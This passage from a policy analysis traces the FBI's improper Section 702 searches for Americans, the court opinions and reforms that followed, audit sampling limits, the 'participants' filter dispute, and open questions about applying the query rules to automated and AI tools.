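The court ordered the government to describe how it would get the FBI to apply the standard properly. According to Haska's (2024) summary of the case, the FBI also had to explain how it interpreted the statute's language on viewing intelligence and evidence of crimes, and assess whether its current systems and practices complied with Section 702.

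### The opinions of 2022 and 2023

The existing certifications were due to expire in November 2021. The court extended them for several months, partly to get more information about the FBI's searches and partly because of an unrelated NSA technique, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled on 21 April 2022.

His opinion became public in May 2023, and press reports put the total number of improper searches at more than 278,000. One analyst had run a batch of searches on over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities. FBI staff had also run more than 20,000 searches on people affiliated with groups suspected of taking part in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.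 The reviewers judged those searches unlikely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

The donor batch resembles the 2019 search for 16,000 people. In each, the FBI had a factual basis for searching only about one name in 2,300, but it searched thousands of others too. Searching only the eight donors for whom it had that basis would probably have been lawful.

EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) reported that Contreras found the FBI's problems "persistent and widespread" and warned that more violations might require a stronger response. But the FBI had changed its software and rules in 2021 and early 2022, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court concluded that the procedures, "as written and as likely to be implemented", satisfied the statute.

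The April 2023 opinion was milder. The court saw improvement and approved the procedures again, though reviewers had still found some improper searches for politically sensitive people. In June 2022, an analyst searched for a US senator and a state senator using only their last names. The analyst had information that a foreign intelligence service was targeting both, but the reviewers decided that the searches did not meet the standard. In October 2022, another employee searched for the Social Security number of a state judge who had complained to the FBI about a police chief. That search lacked both an adequate justification and the advance approval that FBI rules by then required.

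The FBI also ran a set of searches using only a congressman's last name, which reviewers found too broad. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican who sat on the House intelligence committee, said in March 2023 that he believed he was that congressman.

### Why it kept happening

Some of the improper searches were accidental, caused by the design of the FBI's software. Staff used a search page that covered many databases at once, and until the summer of 2021 it included raw Section 702 data unless they opted out. In one system, the opt-out expired after 30 minutes. One analyst ran 110 searches for a research paper without meaning to search the raw data. FBI witnesses told the inspector general that the bureau had chosen this default so that nobody would miss a warning of an attack. The aim is understandable, but the default allowed employees to search Americans' private messages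 without knowing it.

Another default let staff avoid the court-order requirement for searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Before they could read the results of a search for an American, they saw a question about whether they were looking only for such evidence, with "No" already selected. In the first few months after the FBI began following up on "Yes" answers, staff chose "Yes" for 12 searches and could still view the messages. The FBI then decided that "Yes" had been the wrong answer for all 12. When the government reported that staff had made no evidence-of-a-crime searches for Americans over a three-month period, the court said the figure "strains credulity".

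Batch queries multiplied any mistake an employee made. The tool let a user enter thousands of terms with one justification, so nobody had to consider whether the search for each person met the standard. An AI system that ranks 4,000 accounts in one run works like a batch query, since one approved purpose covers everyone on the list whether or not there is a specific reason to examine them.

The misreading of the standard was a more basic problem than either of these. Better defaults help employees who search the raw data by accident, but they don't stop those who search it deliberately because they think it's allowed. The Justice Department's reviewers blamed many of the early violations on "fundamental misunderstandings", and the disputes of 2019 to 2021 suggest that some managers shared them. In 2018, the surveillance court put part of the blame on both the FBI and the Justice Department,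 because they had no common understanding of what "reasonably likely" meant.

Poor records made bad searches hard to find, though they probably didn't cause many of them. Even after the FBI agreed to mark Americans' search terms, its bulk-search tool failed to do so for almost a year and let users read results without giving a reason. By the time the FBI fixed the tool in October 2020, 92 people had run about 353 bulk queries that way. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, reviewers in 2021 found more than 60,000 searches with the wrong label. In over 90% of them, staff had marked an American's search term as not American, so those searches could miss the extra protections.

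### Mistakes and deliberate misuse

The word "abuse" covers very different conduct here. The analyst with the research paper made a mistake. The employees who searched for murder victims did so deliberately, as part of their work, under a reading of the rule that their managers defended. An employee could also knowingly break the rule for personal or political reasons.

The published findings contain little evidence of that last kind. The analyst who ran the donor search gave a foreign-influence reason, and the reviewers agreed for eight of the terms, though the search looks political from the outside and a corrupt official would want a list of people selected by their donations. The FBI also searched for people on both sides of American politics, including racial justice protesters and Capitol rioters, which fits careless vetting better than a partisan campaign.

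That evidence is limited because the FBI didn't require staff to record why they searched for an American until late 2019, and for about two years afterwards many picked a stock reason from a menu. A reviewer could establish from these records that a search had no good basis, but would often struggle to tell whether the employee was lazy or malicious, though the difference may not matter much to the person whose messages came up.

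### What the 278,000 figure counts

The figure counts search terms, not people or decisions. One analyst's decision about the donors produced about 19,000 violations, and a person with two email addresses and a phone number could be counted three times. A search also counts as improper even if it returned nothing or nobody opened the results. The total therefore doesn't show how many Americans had their messages read.

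The record is also incomplete. The reviewers examined only some of the FBI's searches, at some of its offices, and the pandemic interrupted their work. Some searches for Americans had the wrong label, so anyone looking for them by label would have missed them. Press accounts differ slightly on the dates, though most place the searches in 2020 and 2021.

The 278,000 improper searches show that such searches were routine, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The FBI logged as many as 3.4 million searches for Americans in a single year of this period, and reviewers never checked most of them. The 278,000 figure is also much less useful for comparing one year with another, since a single large batch could double a quiet year's total.

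### Why the court kept approving the procedures

From 2018 through at least April 2023, the surveillance court did not again refuse the FBI's procedures because of the bureau's searches. This is partly because the legal test requires judges to predict whether the procedures will protect Americans well enough, given how the court reasonably expects staff to follow them. Each year the government presented a new safeguard that had no record of failure yet.

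The court also weighs privacy against the government's interest, which the appeals court ranks "at the highest level" in foreign intelligence cases. The lower court was reluctant to manage the FBI. In 2020 it criticized the default settings at length, but added that it was not the court's place to tell the government how to design its computer systems.

Just Security argued that the FBI had little reason to avoid further large-scale violations if the court attached no consequences to them. This argument is strong. Refusing approval would not have shut down Section 702, because the court could have rejected only the FBI's search rules, as it did in 2018, and left the rest of the program in place. The 2019 and 2020 approvals both relied on a written-reason rule that the court was doubting by September 2021.

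In the court's defense, it learned from the reports it demanded that the FBI and the Justice Department disagreed, and it held up the 2021 certifications for months while it asked questions. But the public couldn't see most of that pressure at the time. The April 2022 opinion stayed secret for 13 months, until ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2021 FISA Section 702 Certification* (2023). The order describing the FBI's defense of the homicide searches came out in July 2023, almost two years after the court issued it.

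## Which controls reduced improper searches

Improper searches became much rarer. About 9.4% of the FBI searches that Justice Department reviewers checked in 2021 failed the query standard. The share fell to 3.1% in 2022 and to less than 1% in the year after April 2024, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General. The decline is harder to attribute to a particular safeguard, because the government introduced at least six between June 2021 and April 2024, some only months apart.

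Which controls reduced improper searches matters to anyone who wants similar rules for AI outputs, because some controls take much more work than others. Once a programmer has changed a default setting, it needs very little further work. Requiring a lawyer to approve each search takes up a lawyer's time for as long as the rule lasts.

### Leaving raw data out by default

In 2021, on orders from Justice Department leaders, the FBI changed two search systems to exclude raw Section 702 data unless the employee chose to include it. It changed the page that searched many databases at once in June, and its main system for FISA data in August. The FBI also developed a reminder for employees who left the data out, in case they had meant to search it.

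The number most often linked to this change, a 93% drop in FBI searches for Americans between the first and second halves of 2021, is weaker evidence than it looks. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report that searches fell from 3,171,012 to 223,041, but add in a footnote that a few large batches run by one user made up almost all of the first figure. That user was looking for possible American victims of Russian hackers who were trying to get into critical infrastructure, and most of the drop would have happened anyway once that work ended. A new rule on large batches also began in June.

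The surveillance court compared three months after the change with three months from earlier in 2021, and in April 2022 it called the new default the "only apparent explanation" for the decline. If the earlier months included the hacking batches, the court's comparison has the same flaw. Counts of searches for foreigners might have helped isolate the effect, because the new default applied to those searches too. The FBI told the board's staff that it couldn't reconstruct those numbers because it had shut down a critical system and lost personnel.

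Even without the totals, the case for the default is good, because it ended almost all accidental searches. Accidental inclusion of raw data was not among the causes reviewers found for the searches for Americans that failed the standard in 2024 and 2025.

### A lawyer's approval for batches

From June 2021, an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch that would produce 100 or more searches. In September 2023, the FBI extended the rule to every batch. The aim was to have a second person review a decision before the software repeated it across the batch.

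Reviewers traced tens of thousands of improper searches to batches run between 2019 and 2021. They now check every batch. Between September 2023 and the inspector general's report two years later, they found only two batch searches that failed the standard.

Part of that improvement came from staff no longer running searches in batches. Lawyers approved 51 batches in the spring of 2022, one in the fall of 2023 and none the following winter. The approval rule may not explain the whole decline, because in September 2023 the FBI also removed FISA data from the system in which the batch tool ran. A better test came in 2025, when the number of searches run in batches rose from 673 to 3,486 and the board's staff still found few violations.

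The older totals also reflect a counting rule under which every search in a batch counts as improper if one term fails the standard. A batch of 50 phone numbers in which two fail therefore adds 50 violations. The rule probably inflated some of the earlier figures, but it made little difference to the count of campaign donor searches, because all but eight of those 19,000 searches lacked a basis.

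### Senior approval for politically sensitive terms

In March 2022 the FBI began requiring approval from its deputy director and a senior lawyer before anyone searched for a public official, a political candidate, a prominent member of a political organization or a journalist. Searches for religious organizations and their leaders needed an FBI lawyer's approval.

Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he asked whether each search was lawful and whether the FBI could get the information less intrusively. He recalled declining several requests, and another witness remembered him declining two or three. Some requests waited for weeks or months.

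Staff marked 1,075 searches as sensitive in the year after April 2024, and none failed the query standard. But reviewers found nine sensitive searches that lacked the right approval. Seven of these concerned the media, and an FBI lawyer had seen the form but did not remind the employee to get the deputy director's approval too.

Congress wrote the requirement into law in April 2024 and barred political appointees from approving sensitive searches and batches. *Review and Reform* (Klein, 2026), testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in favor of Section 702, describes the bar as covering all searches for Americans, but the inspector general describes a narrower one.

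The bar on political appointees approving sensitive searches depends on the type of job a person holds. According to the FBI, its director is its only political appointee. Dan Bongino had not been a career FBI employee, but he could approve sensitive searches when he became deputy director in March 2025 because the bureau classes that post as career. The inspector general found no violations of the bar, but it would do little to stop a president's ally in a career post from approving a political search.

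Sensitive searches rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the board's staff that the likely causes were operational need and growing familiarity with the rules, but it has not studied the question. Outsiders can't check whether approval became easier to get, because the FBI keeps no record of the requests its deputy director rejects. The inspector general recommended keeping one and suggested that a spreadsheet would do. The FBI replied that this would use resources without protecting anyone's privacy. That is a poor answer, because without a record of rejections, no one can tell whether an official approves every request or rejects half of them.

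### A reason before the search

Late in 2021 the FBI replaced its menu of stock reasons with a box where employees had to explain in their own words why a search for an American was likely to find something. At first they wrote the explanation after running the search but before reading the messages. They could also see metadata, such as who had written to whom, without giving any reason.

Reviewers then found employees who had used workarounds to open the messages without writing anything. One had labeled an American as a foreigner to do this. In September 2023 the FBI made the box appear before the search, which closed the workarounds.

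The introduction of the box could explain the fall in the failure rate from 9.4% to 3.1%, but the other changes of 2021 and 2022 could explain it equally well. Reviewers and the inspector general think the box probably helped because it makes people consider the standard before they search, though this is mostly informed opinion. The benefit to oversight is easier to see, because a lawyer or auditor can't easily judge a search without knowing what the searcher was thinking at the time.

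Since June 2023, at least one mid-sized FBI field office has required written reasons for every search, including searches for foreigners, along with a lawyer's approval. Some FBI staff worry that writing these reasons would take too much time, but people at that office told the inspector general that the work was manageable and that agents liked having a record to protect them if anyone questioned a search later.

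### Escalating penalties

The FBI introduced penalties for careless searching in June 2023. After a first finding of negligence, an employee loses access to FISA data until they complete new training, including a session with a lawyer. After a second finding within 24 months, the employee must also sit in on a Justice Department review and have a lawyer approve all their searches for two weeks to a year. A third finding leads to a decision on whether the employee should have access at all. Suspected recklessness or deliberate misuse goes directly to the FBI's Inspection Division.

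By November 2024, the FBI had decided more than 800 cases under these rules. It found negligence in six and referred one employee for investigation over searches for members of the media. No one had a second finding of negligence.

The process probably deters people more than the penalties do. Some employees waited months for a decision, and staff began to talk about "FISA jail". *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, states that employees lose access immediately after any violation. According to the inspector general, however, suspension is not automatic, and officials sometimes waive it for mistakes such as typing errors. Employees might understandably believe the harsher version, since it appears in the government's own fact sheet.

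### The 2024 reform act

Congress renewed Section 702 on 20 April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which turned most of the safeguards described above from FBI policy into law. It also required advance approval of every search for an American and banned most searches made only for evidence of a crime. The Justice Department had to audit every search for an American within 180 days. When the FBI searched for a member of Congress, it had to notify congressional leaders and usually the member concerned.

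The FBI went further than the act required by letting only lawyers, not supervisors, give the approval. Justice Department reviewers began checking each week's searches the following week. The FBI's own auditors also read them, so three people normally looked at each search.

Over the first year, reviewers checked 9,089 searches that the FBI had labeled as searches for Americans, and found that 127 broke a rule. About half of those met the query standard but broke a procedural rule, usually because nobody had approved the search. The other 68 failed the standard itself:

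| Reason for failing the standard | Searches |
|---|---|
| Typing error in the search term | 37 |
| Term or results broader than the approved search | 13 |
| Too few facts to expect a result | 18 |

A search for a mistyped name counts as improper because the employee has no reason to expect foreign intelligence about whoever has that name. The 18 searches that had too few facts to justify them are closest to the conduct that alarmed the surveillance court.

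The board's staff put compliance for the year at 98.66%, citing the inspector general, whose own totals work out to 98.60%. The official fact sheet gives 98.9% without stating the period, but the differences among these figures are too small to matter.

The pattern of errors is evidence that advance approval works. In most failures, a lawyer had approved a proper search, but the employee then typed it wrongly or left out a limit. Lawyers seem to have caught or deterred most searches based on a misreading of the standard.

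Since the act passed, reviewers have reported no improper searches made only for evidence of a crime. Permitted searches of this kind rose from 114 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, though the later figure may include repeats. The FBI says much of the growth in its batch searches came from this work, because it had more evidence to find for disclosure in court cases.

### How the inspector general ranked the reforms

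Congress asked the DOJ Office of the Inspector General to identify each reform responsible for the improvement. The office declined to measure their effects separately because so many had been introduced together. It published no formal ranking, but its wording suggests a rough order.

| Control | Began | Required by | Inspector general's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data left out by default | June–August 2021 | Justice Department leaders | "Major impact" |
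| Ban on most crime-only searches | April 2024 | Congress | Effectively ended improper ones, according to reviewers |
| Lawyer's approval for batches | June 2021, all batches from September 2023 | FBI | Improved compliance, according to reviewers |
| Senior approval for sensitive terms | March 2022 | Justice Department leaders | Probably reduced violations |
| Reason in the employee's own words | Late 2021, before the search from September 2023 | FBI, after criticism from the court | Probably contributed |
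| Approval of every search for an American | April 2024 | Congress | Probably contributed, according to reviewers |
| Escalating penalties | June 2023 | FBI, after questions from Congress | Probably helped, by an unknown amount |

The office also credited better training and outside oversight. It couldn't tell whether tying field office chiefs' bonuses partly to FISA compliance had any effect.

Two audits by the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing give the best before-and-after comparison. The first found that 82% of 2,159 searches made between April 2020 and March 2021 met the standard. The second, designed to test the new default, batch approval and training, found that 96% of 558 searches made between July 2021 and March 2022 met it. Both audits covered other FISA data as well as Section 702 data. The Justice Department says the auditors got better at applying the standard between the two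 audits, which may explain some of the increase.

These figures suggest that much of the improvement came before Congress acted. The inspector general warned that, given the FBI's history, one year of data under the 2024 act could not show whether the progress would last. The office relied on the Justice Department's judgment of each search rather than checking individual searches itself.

### Reading the yearly counts

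| Year (December to November) | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The two halves of 2021 add up to about 3.39 million, more than the 2.96 million in the table, probably because the later count leaves out repeated terms. This difference in counting also helps explain how reviewers could check 9,089 searches in a year when the official totals were lower.

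A falling count means that fewer Americans had their names searched, which is a gain for privacy, but it doesn't show that a larger share of the searches was proper. Measuring that requires the error rate, which before 2024 came from samples of field offices. The rate was 5.29% between December 2023 and May 2024, but it would have been 1.61% without the searches of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules. A change of three or four points from one half-year to the next could therefore reflect a single employee's searches.

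The full audit removed most of that problem, but only for searches that staff had labeled correctly. In one set of reviews, the Justice Department found that 64 of the 10,667 searches it examined that were labeled as searches for foreigners were really for Americans. These figures also leave out searches made with a filter tool that kept no record of its use until 2025.

### Searches that staff no longer run

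Some officials now worry about the opposite problem, that FBI employees avoid searches they should make. Klein gives the example of Nidal Hasan, an Army major who carried out the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, Texas. The government had already collected emails between Hasan and Anwar al-Awlaki, a terrorist cleric. A commission later faulted investigators for not searching the database to see whether Awlaki had replied. In a more recent case, the FBI said that a search for an American had revealed a link to a foreign terrorist group, and that agents stopped an attack within weeks.

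Witnesses told the inspector general that paperwork, weariness with audits and fear of discipline might make staff reluctant to run searches. The employees who run searches said they had heard of reluctant colleagues, but none said they were reluctant themselves. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied the question.

The Justice Department also told the board's staff of anecdotal reports that some employees read through raw data by hand instead of searching it. If so, the rules may harm privacy somewhat, since a person who reads a whole file sees more strangers' messages than one who searches for a name. Reading by hand also wouldn't appear in the search counts.

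Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*, a report on an FBI letter to Congress, says that 38% of searches for Americans returned some Section 702 data in 2024 and 28% did in 2025. Applied to the yearly totals, those percentages give about 2,100 searches that returned data in each year, so the 1,900 extra searches in 2025 seem to have produced almost no additional matches. This is mild evidence against the idea that a great many useful searches went unmade in 2024, but it is far from conclusive because some matches matter much more than others.

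The controls may be most likely to discourage searches on behalf of victims. The official fact sheet counts 786 victim searches among the 7,413 in 2025, whereas the search for the Russian hackers' targets produced millions of queries in a few months of 2021. The cybersecurity staff in request (a) want to warn the victims in the ransomware map, but they might give up on this worthwhile task if each of the 300 names needed its own form and a lawyer's signature.

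### How many searches an auditor must read

Suppose a share *f* of all searches is improper and an auditor reads *n* searches chosen at random. Each is proper with probability 1 − *f*, so all *n* are proper with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The auditor therefore has a probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* of catching at least one improper search.

The table uses three values of *f*. The first is close to the share of searches that broke any rule in the year after the 2024 act, and the second is close to the share made with too few facts. The third represents a rare and serious misuse, such as an official looking up a rival.

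| Searches read (*n*) | *f* = 1.4% | *f* = 0.2% | *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 76% | 18% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 63% | 5% |
| 1,500 | over 99.9% | 95% | 14% |

A sample of 100 searches is usually enough to show that a rule is causing trouble, but even a sample of 1,500 will probably miss a violation that happens once in 10,000 searches. This is a strong argument for reading every search when there are only a few thousand a year, as there have been since 2024. In 2021 there were nearly three million, too many to read by hand.

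The formula assumes that the auditor draws from all searches at random. In practice, reviewers often choose field offices first and then sample searches there, and violations tend to cluster. If one office out of 50 made all the improper searches and reviewers visited 18 offices at random, they would have a 36% chance of visiting that office, however many searches they read at each. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every violation they read. If auditors spot only half of them, *f* is effectively halved.

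Unrecorded uses are a worse problem, because an auditor can only draw from the log. If 100 of 10,000 database uses were improper and none of those 100 were logged, an auditor who read every entry would find no improper uses and would report perfect compliance. Justice Department reviewers depend on the log too, since they work from records the FBI sends them and cannot access its search systems themselves.

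By analogy, an agency could log every time someone opened the ransomware map or searched it for a name, but it would have no log of what happened after a clerk copied the 300 accounts into a spreadsheet. The clerk could compare the copy with donation records without opening the map again, so an audit of the map would provide little evidence about request (c).

### Weaker overseers

The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing has never had a full staff. During the inspector general's review, its national security unit had three employees, three contractors, and more than a dozen vacancies. A government hiring freeze in January 2025 kept it from filling those positions. In March, the FBI told the staff that the office would lose its separate status and become part of the Inspection Division, and the office's head resigned in April. The board's staff reported that the office's function and staffing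 stayed the same after the move. The contract for the outside auditors ends in 2026.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is in a worse state. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump removed its three Democrats in 2025, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. The board released the April 2026 staff report under its rules for operating without a quorum. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said nobody should take the report seriously, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*. The board answered that it had adopted those rules in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

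The criticism affects the staff report's counts, which come from the agencies and mostly agree with the inspector general's, less than its emphasis on searches that the FBI fails to make. That emphasis is a judgment that a full board might have disagreed about in public.

The inspector general's office credits oversight with uncovering the earlier violations. If the overseers grow weaker, they will probably report fewer violations, and to outsiders that would look the same as better compliance.

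The Justice Department's legal duty to audit every FBI search for an American was due to end on 20 April 2026. The inspector general had recommended that the audits continue after that date, and the FBI wrote in September 2025 that it would keep working with the reviewers to check all of these searches. In March 2026, the official fact sheet still listed the share under review as 100%. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the full audits continued after April.

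FBI staff can keep searching the data until March 2027. The rules on approval, written reasons and default settings probably remain in force until then, because they were part of the court-approved procedures. Congress imposed the full audit separately, as a temporary duty on the Justice Department, so the court's approval of the procedures may not have extended it.

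## What counts as a search when software filters or summarizes

The Justice Department's reviewers can audit only the searches that the FBI's systems record, and those systems record only what the FBI treats as a search. So the definition of a search determines which uses of an American's messages need a reason, an approval and an audit. For more than ten years the FBI had a tool that let staff pick out one person's messages from a menu, and the bureau did not count this as a search.

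### The definition in the procedures

All four agencies with access to raw data define a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" raw contents or metadata from the agency's own system. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board says a term is generally a keyword or an identifier like an email address. The intelligence agencies' public web page *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* compares a query to an internet search in which a trained employee enters terms and reviews the results.

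Under the FBI's *Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024), an employee may sort a query's results by attributes such as date or time without this counting as another query. Suppose an agent searches for a foreign hacker's address and gets 2,000 messages. The agent can put them in date order without running a new query, but typing in the address of the billing clerk at the Denver hospital is a query, and because she is American, it also needs a written reason and advance approval. The procedures don't specify how to treat a click on the clerk's address in a list beside the results.

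A combination of facts can be a US person query term, even without a name, if together the facts are reasonably likely to identify one or more specific US persons. In the FBI's example, "Ford Crown Victoria" does not identify anyone, but adding a license plate number can identify the owner. Under the procedures, deciding whether a term qualifies may require a case-by-case judgment by a trained professional, which would be hard for search software to make.

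The definition also applies only to raw data. Once an analyst has turned messages into a report or a map, searching that product is not a query under these procedures, even if it contains a lot of information about Americans.

### The FBI's participants filter

From 2014, the tool was part of one of the FBI's main systems for FISA data. After a first search, an analyst could choose an FBI case number or a targeted account, see a list of the "participants" who had been in touch with the target, and select one to read that person's messages. In at least one version of the tool, the list also showed how often each participant appeared. An analyst could therefore learn, without selecting anyone, that an American had written to a target 40 times.

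Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter during a field office visit in August 2024. The surveillance court mentioned it in a footnote the next month and ordered the government to find out whether using it amounted to querying. On 7 February 2025 the department reported that it did. When an analyst selected a participant, the software ran a new search of the raw data with that participant's account as a search term, rather than just sorting earlier results.

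Because the FBI had not treated these selections as queries, the filter did not require a reason or an approval, and the system did not record each use. The department told the court that it had no historical data to check whether past uses had followed the rules. The FBI switched the filter off in February 2025 at the department's direction.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court recounted all this in its opinion of 18 March 2025 and still approved the FBI's procedures. The court noted that the FBI had promised to notify it if the FBI decided to bring the filter back, and to explain how the filter would comply. Later that year the FBI rebuilt the filter so that each selection counted as a query and triggered the usual prompts. The Justice Department found the new version compliant and informed the court, and the FBI switched the filter on again.

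### The ruling of March 2026

The court addressed filters again when it renewed the program's procedures on 17 March 2026. Its opinion is still classified, so most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials and press reports.

According to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), one person familiar with the ruling said the judge had raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The New York Times, which broke the story on 9 April, reported that the judge had ordered the agencies to re-engineer the tools because narrowing results to an American's messages effectively turns a search for a foreign target into a US person query. Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed those details.

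The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing based on reports in the Times and The Washington Post, adds the CIA to the list of agencies. It describes the FBI's tool as different from the filter the bureau shut off in 2025, and says the Justice Department seemed to have approved it.

The best evidence from the government itself is a set of unclassified talking points that Nextgov/FCW obtained. They confirm that the court thought the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies", and that the administration had until 16 April to appeal or correct the problem. The statute allows 30 days to correct a defect, and 16 April is 30 days after the ruling, so the court probably found a legal defect rather than only offering advice. No public source seems to establish whether the government appealed, rebuilt the tools, or did both.

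If the Times report is right, the court went further in 2026 than the Justice Department had in 2025. The department's finding depended on the fact that the filter sent a new search to the database. A programmer could have built a filter that instead loaded every result first and then hid all but one person's messages. The analyst would have seen the same screen, but the agency could have called it sorting rather than searching. Under the reported ruling, that filter would also count as a search, because the test is what the analyst ends up with.

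### The fight over publishing the ruling

The law requires the government to declassify and publish significant opinions of the surveillance court, and the administration has promised in its documentation to complete a review within 180 days. For the March 2026 ruling, that period ended on 13 September 2026. ODNI (2025) released the March 2025 opinion on 12 September 2025, two days before its 180-day period ended.

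The deadline had passed without a release by 24 September, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the Attorney General, Todd Blanche. They accused the administration of breaking the law and asked for an explanation by 6 November, along with the names of the officials responsible. This account comes from VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. Three days after the letter became public, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) also accused the administration of breaking the law.

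EPIC requested the opinion in October under the Freedom of Information Act. When it got no response, it sued ODNI in the federal district court in Washington on 24 November, 72 days after the deadline. The ruling was still secret four days later, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026).

Officials may need time to remove details of classified tools, but ODNI published the court's 2025 opinion on time, and that opinion described the FBI's filter well enough for an outsider to understand the problem. The delay also leaves Congress to decide whether to restore Section 702 without a public explanation of what the court found wrong with the searches.

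### A dispute about sorting, or a way around the rules

The oversight board's staff treat the original filter as a fairly minor technical problem. They think the privacy risk was probably minimal, because a filter selection nearly always returned messages that the first search had already retrieved. The Justice Department thought most of the filter searches, though not necessarily all, would have met the query standard if the first search did. It also found no sign that anyone had used the filter for an improper search of an American.

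This argument has some merit. An agent who is allowed to read all 2,000 of the hacker's messages can find the clerk's by scrolling. Messages between a hacker and a clerk at a hospital he attacked are also quite likely to contain foreign intelligence.

But the argument gets weaker as the first set of results grows. Analysts could start from a whole case, which might hold far more messages than anyone would read. Someone whose three messages would have gone unnoticed there becomes easy to find once her address is in a menu. The argument also resembles the agencies' older claim that a query collects nothing new, and Congress imposed rules on queries despite that claim.

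Meeting the query standard would not have been enough, because the filter skipped the written reasons and approvals that were required for searches for Americans by 2024. The lack of evidence of misuse is not very reassuring, since the department had no records of past uses to examine.

The Brennan Center calls the episode a systemic violation of the 2024 reform act. The *FISA Terms Glossary* (2026) from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, says the filter masks the true number of searches. These critics are more convincing about the numbers than about any intent to evade the law. The filter was four years old when Congress first required agencies to record US person query terms, and ten years old when the 2024 act passed, so nobody designed it to get around either law.

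The agencies' use of the later tools is harder to excuse, because by February 2025 they knew that using a filter could count as a query. If they kept using similar tools without records or approvals, as the press reports suggest, they knowingly took a risk. They may still have believed in good faith that the new designs only sorted results, and the classified opinion probably contains the best evidence on that point.

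The official counts are too low. The FBI reported 5,518 searches for Americans in 2024, but that figure leaves out uses of the filter. If employees had selected an American from the filter menu 22 times each working day across the whole bureau, the true total would have been about twice as high. That rate is only illustrative, and the real number could be much smaller or larger. The high compliance rates of those years also leave out uses of the filter, because they cover only recorded searches.

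The change in counting could explain some of the reported rise to 7,413 searches in 2025, because the rebuilt filter records each selection, including activity that used to go uncounted. It probably doesn't explain most of the rise. Anyone who appears in the filter's menu has sent or received a message in the data, so a large number of filter searches should have raised the share of searches that returned something. That share fell from 38% to 28%, according to the figures in the FBI's letter to Congress.

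### Published rules on automated and AI tools

No published agency procedure or court opinion seems to cover how the query rules apply to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, which appeared after Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, found that Congress had not addressed the use of AI in the program. If the surveillance court has addressed it, its analysis is classified.

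The agencies may well be using such tools on this data already. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, announced deals with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The announcement did not necessarily cover Section 702 data. EPIC cites a New Yorker story suggesting that the AI company Anthropic was willing to let the government use its tools to analyze that data. Former officials writing for Just Security say AI use in government surveillance programs is expanding rapidly, and they consider this a reason for Congress to ask harder questions before renewing the law.

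The NSA's *Querying Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) contain the closest published rule, which exempts "processing" from the definition of a query. Processing includes any action that a machine initiates to identify, curate, label or organize raw data, which would cover an AI model that sorts incoming messages by topic. The exemption ends when the action presents information for a human to inspect, or when a machine, without human inspection, produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

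An action that loses the exemption is a query only if it meets the ordinary definition, and someone still has to decide whether the software used terms to retrieve raw data. The FBI's 2024 procedures have no general exemption for processing, so that question arises from the start at the FBI.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* (2026), a note in the Texas Law Review, argues that the court has recently approved automated tools of this kind for the NSA and the CIA. The public versions of the documents black out the details, so the note's inference that the tools probably work like a search engine with a language model inside is a reasonable guess.

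Two other problems in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion are useful evidence about automation, although neither appears to involve a language model. An NSA system automatically searched Section 702 data for identifiers the agency was already tracking under Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs much American spying abroad. Nobody had confirmed that these searches met the query standard. The government argued that they did in practice, and that suspending them would significantly degrade the NSA's reporting. The court was not fully persuaded and asked for more information. The court and the government both treated the automated searches as queries, even though no analyst had typed in each identifier.

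The second problem concerned automatic alerts at the FBI that attached marks to messages. The alerts themselves may have involved queries. The FBI's deletion software could also treat a marked message as one that a person had reviewed, and keep it past the five-year limit. The bureau couldn't tell which marks had come from alerts. An AI system that labeled every incoming message could cause the same problem across an entire database, unless the deletion software distinguished the AI's labels from a person's.

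### Four uses of the ransomware map

In the ransomware example, the definition becomes difficult to apply if the agency keeps the AI system running as an assistant with access to the map of 4,000 accounts and the raw messages behind it. No court has published a decision on such a case, so the argument for applying the query rules to the assistant rests on the rules' wording.

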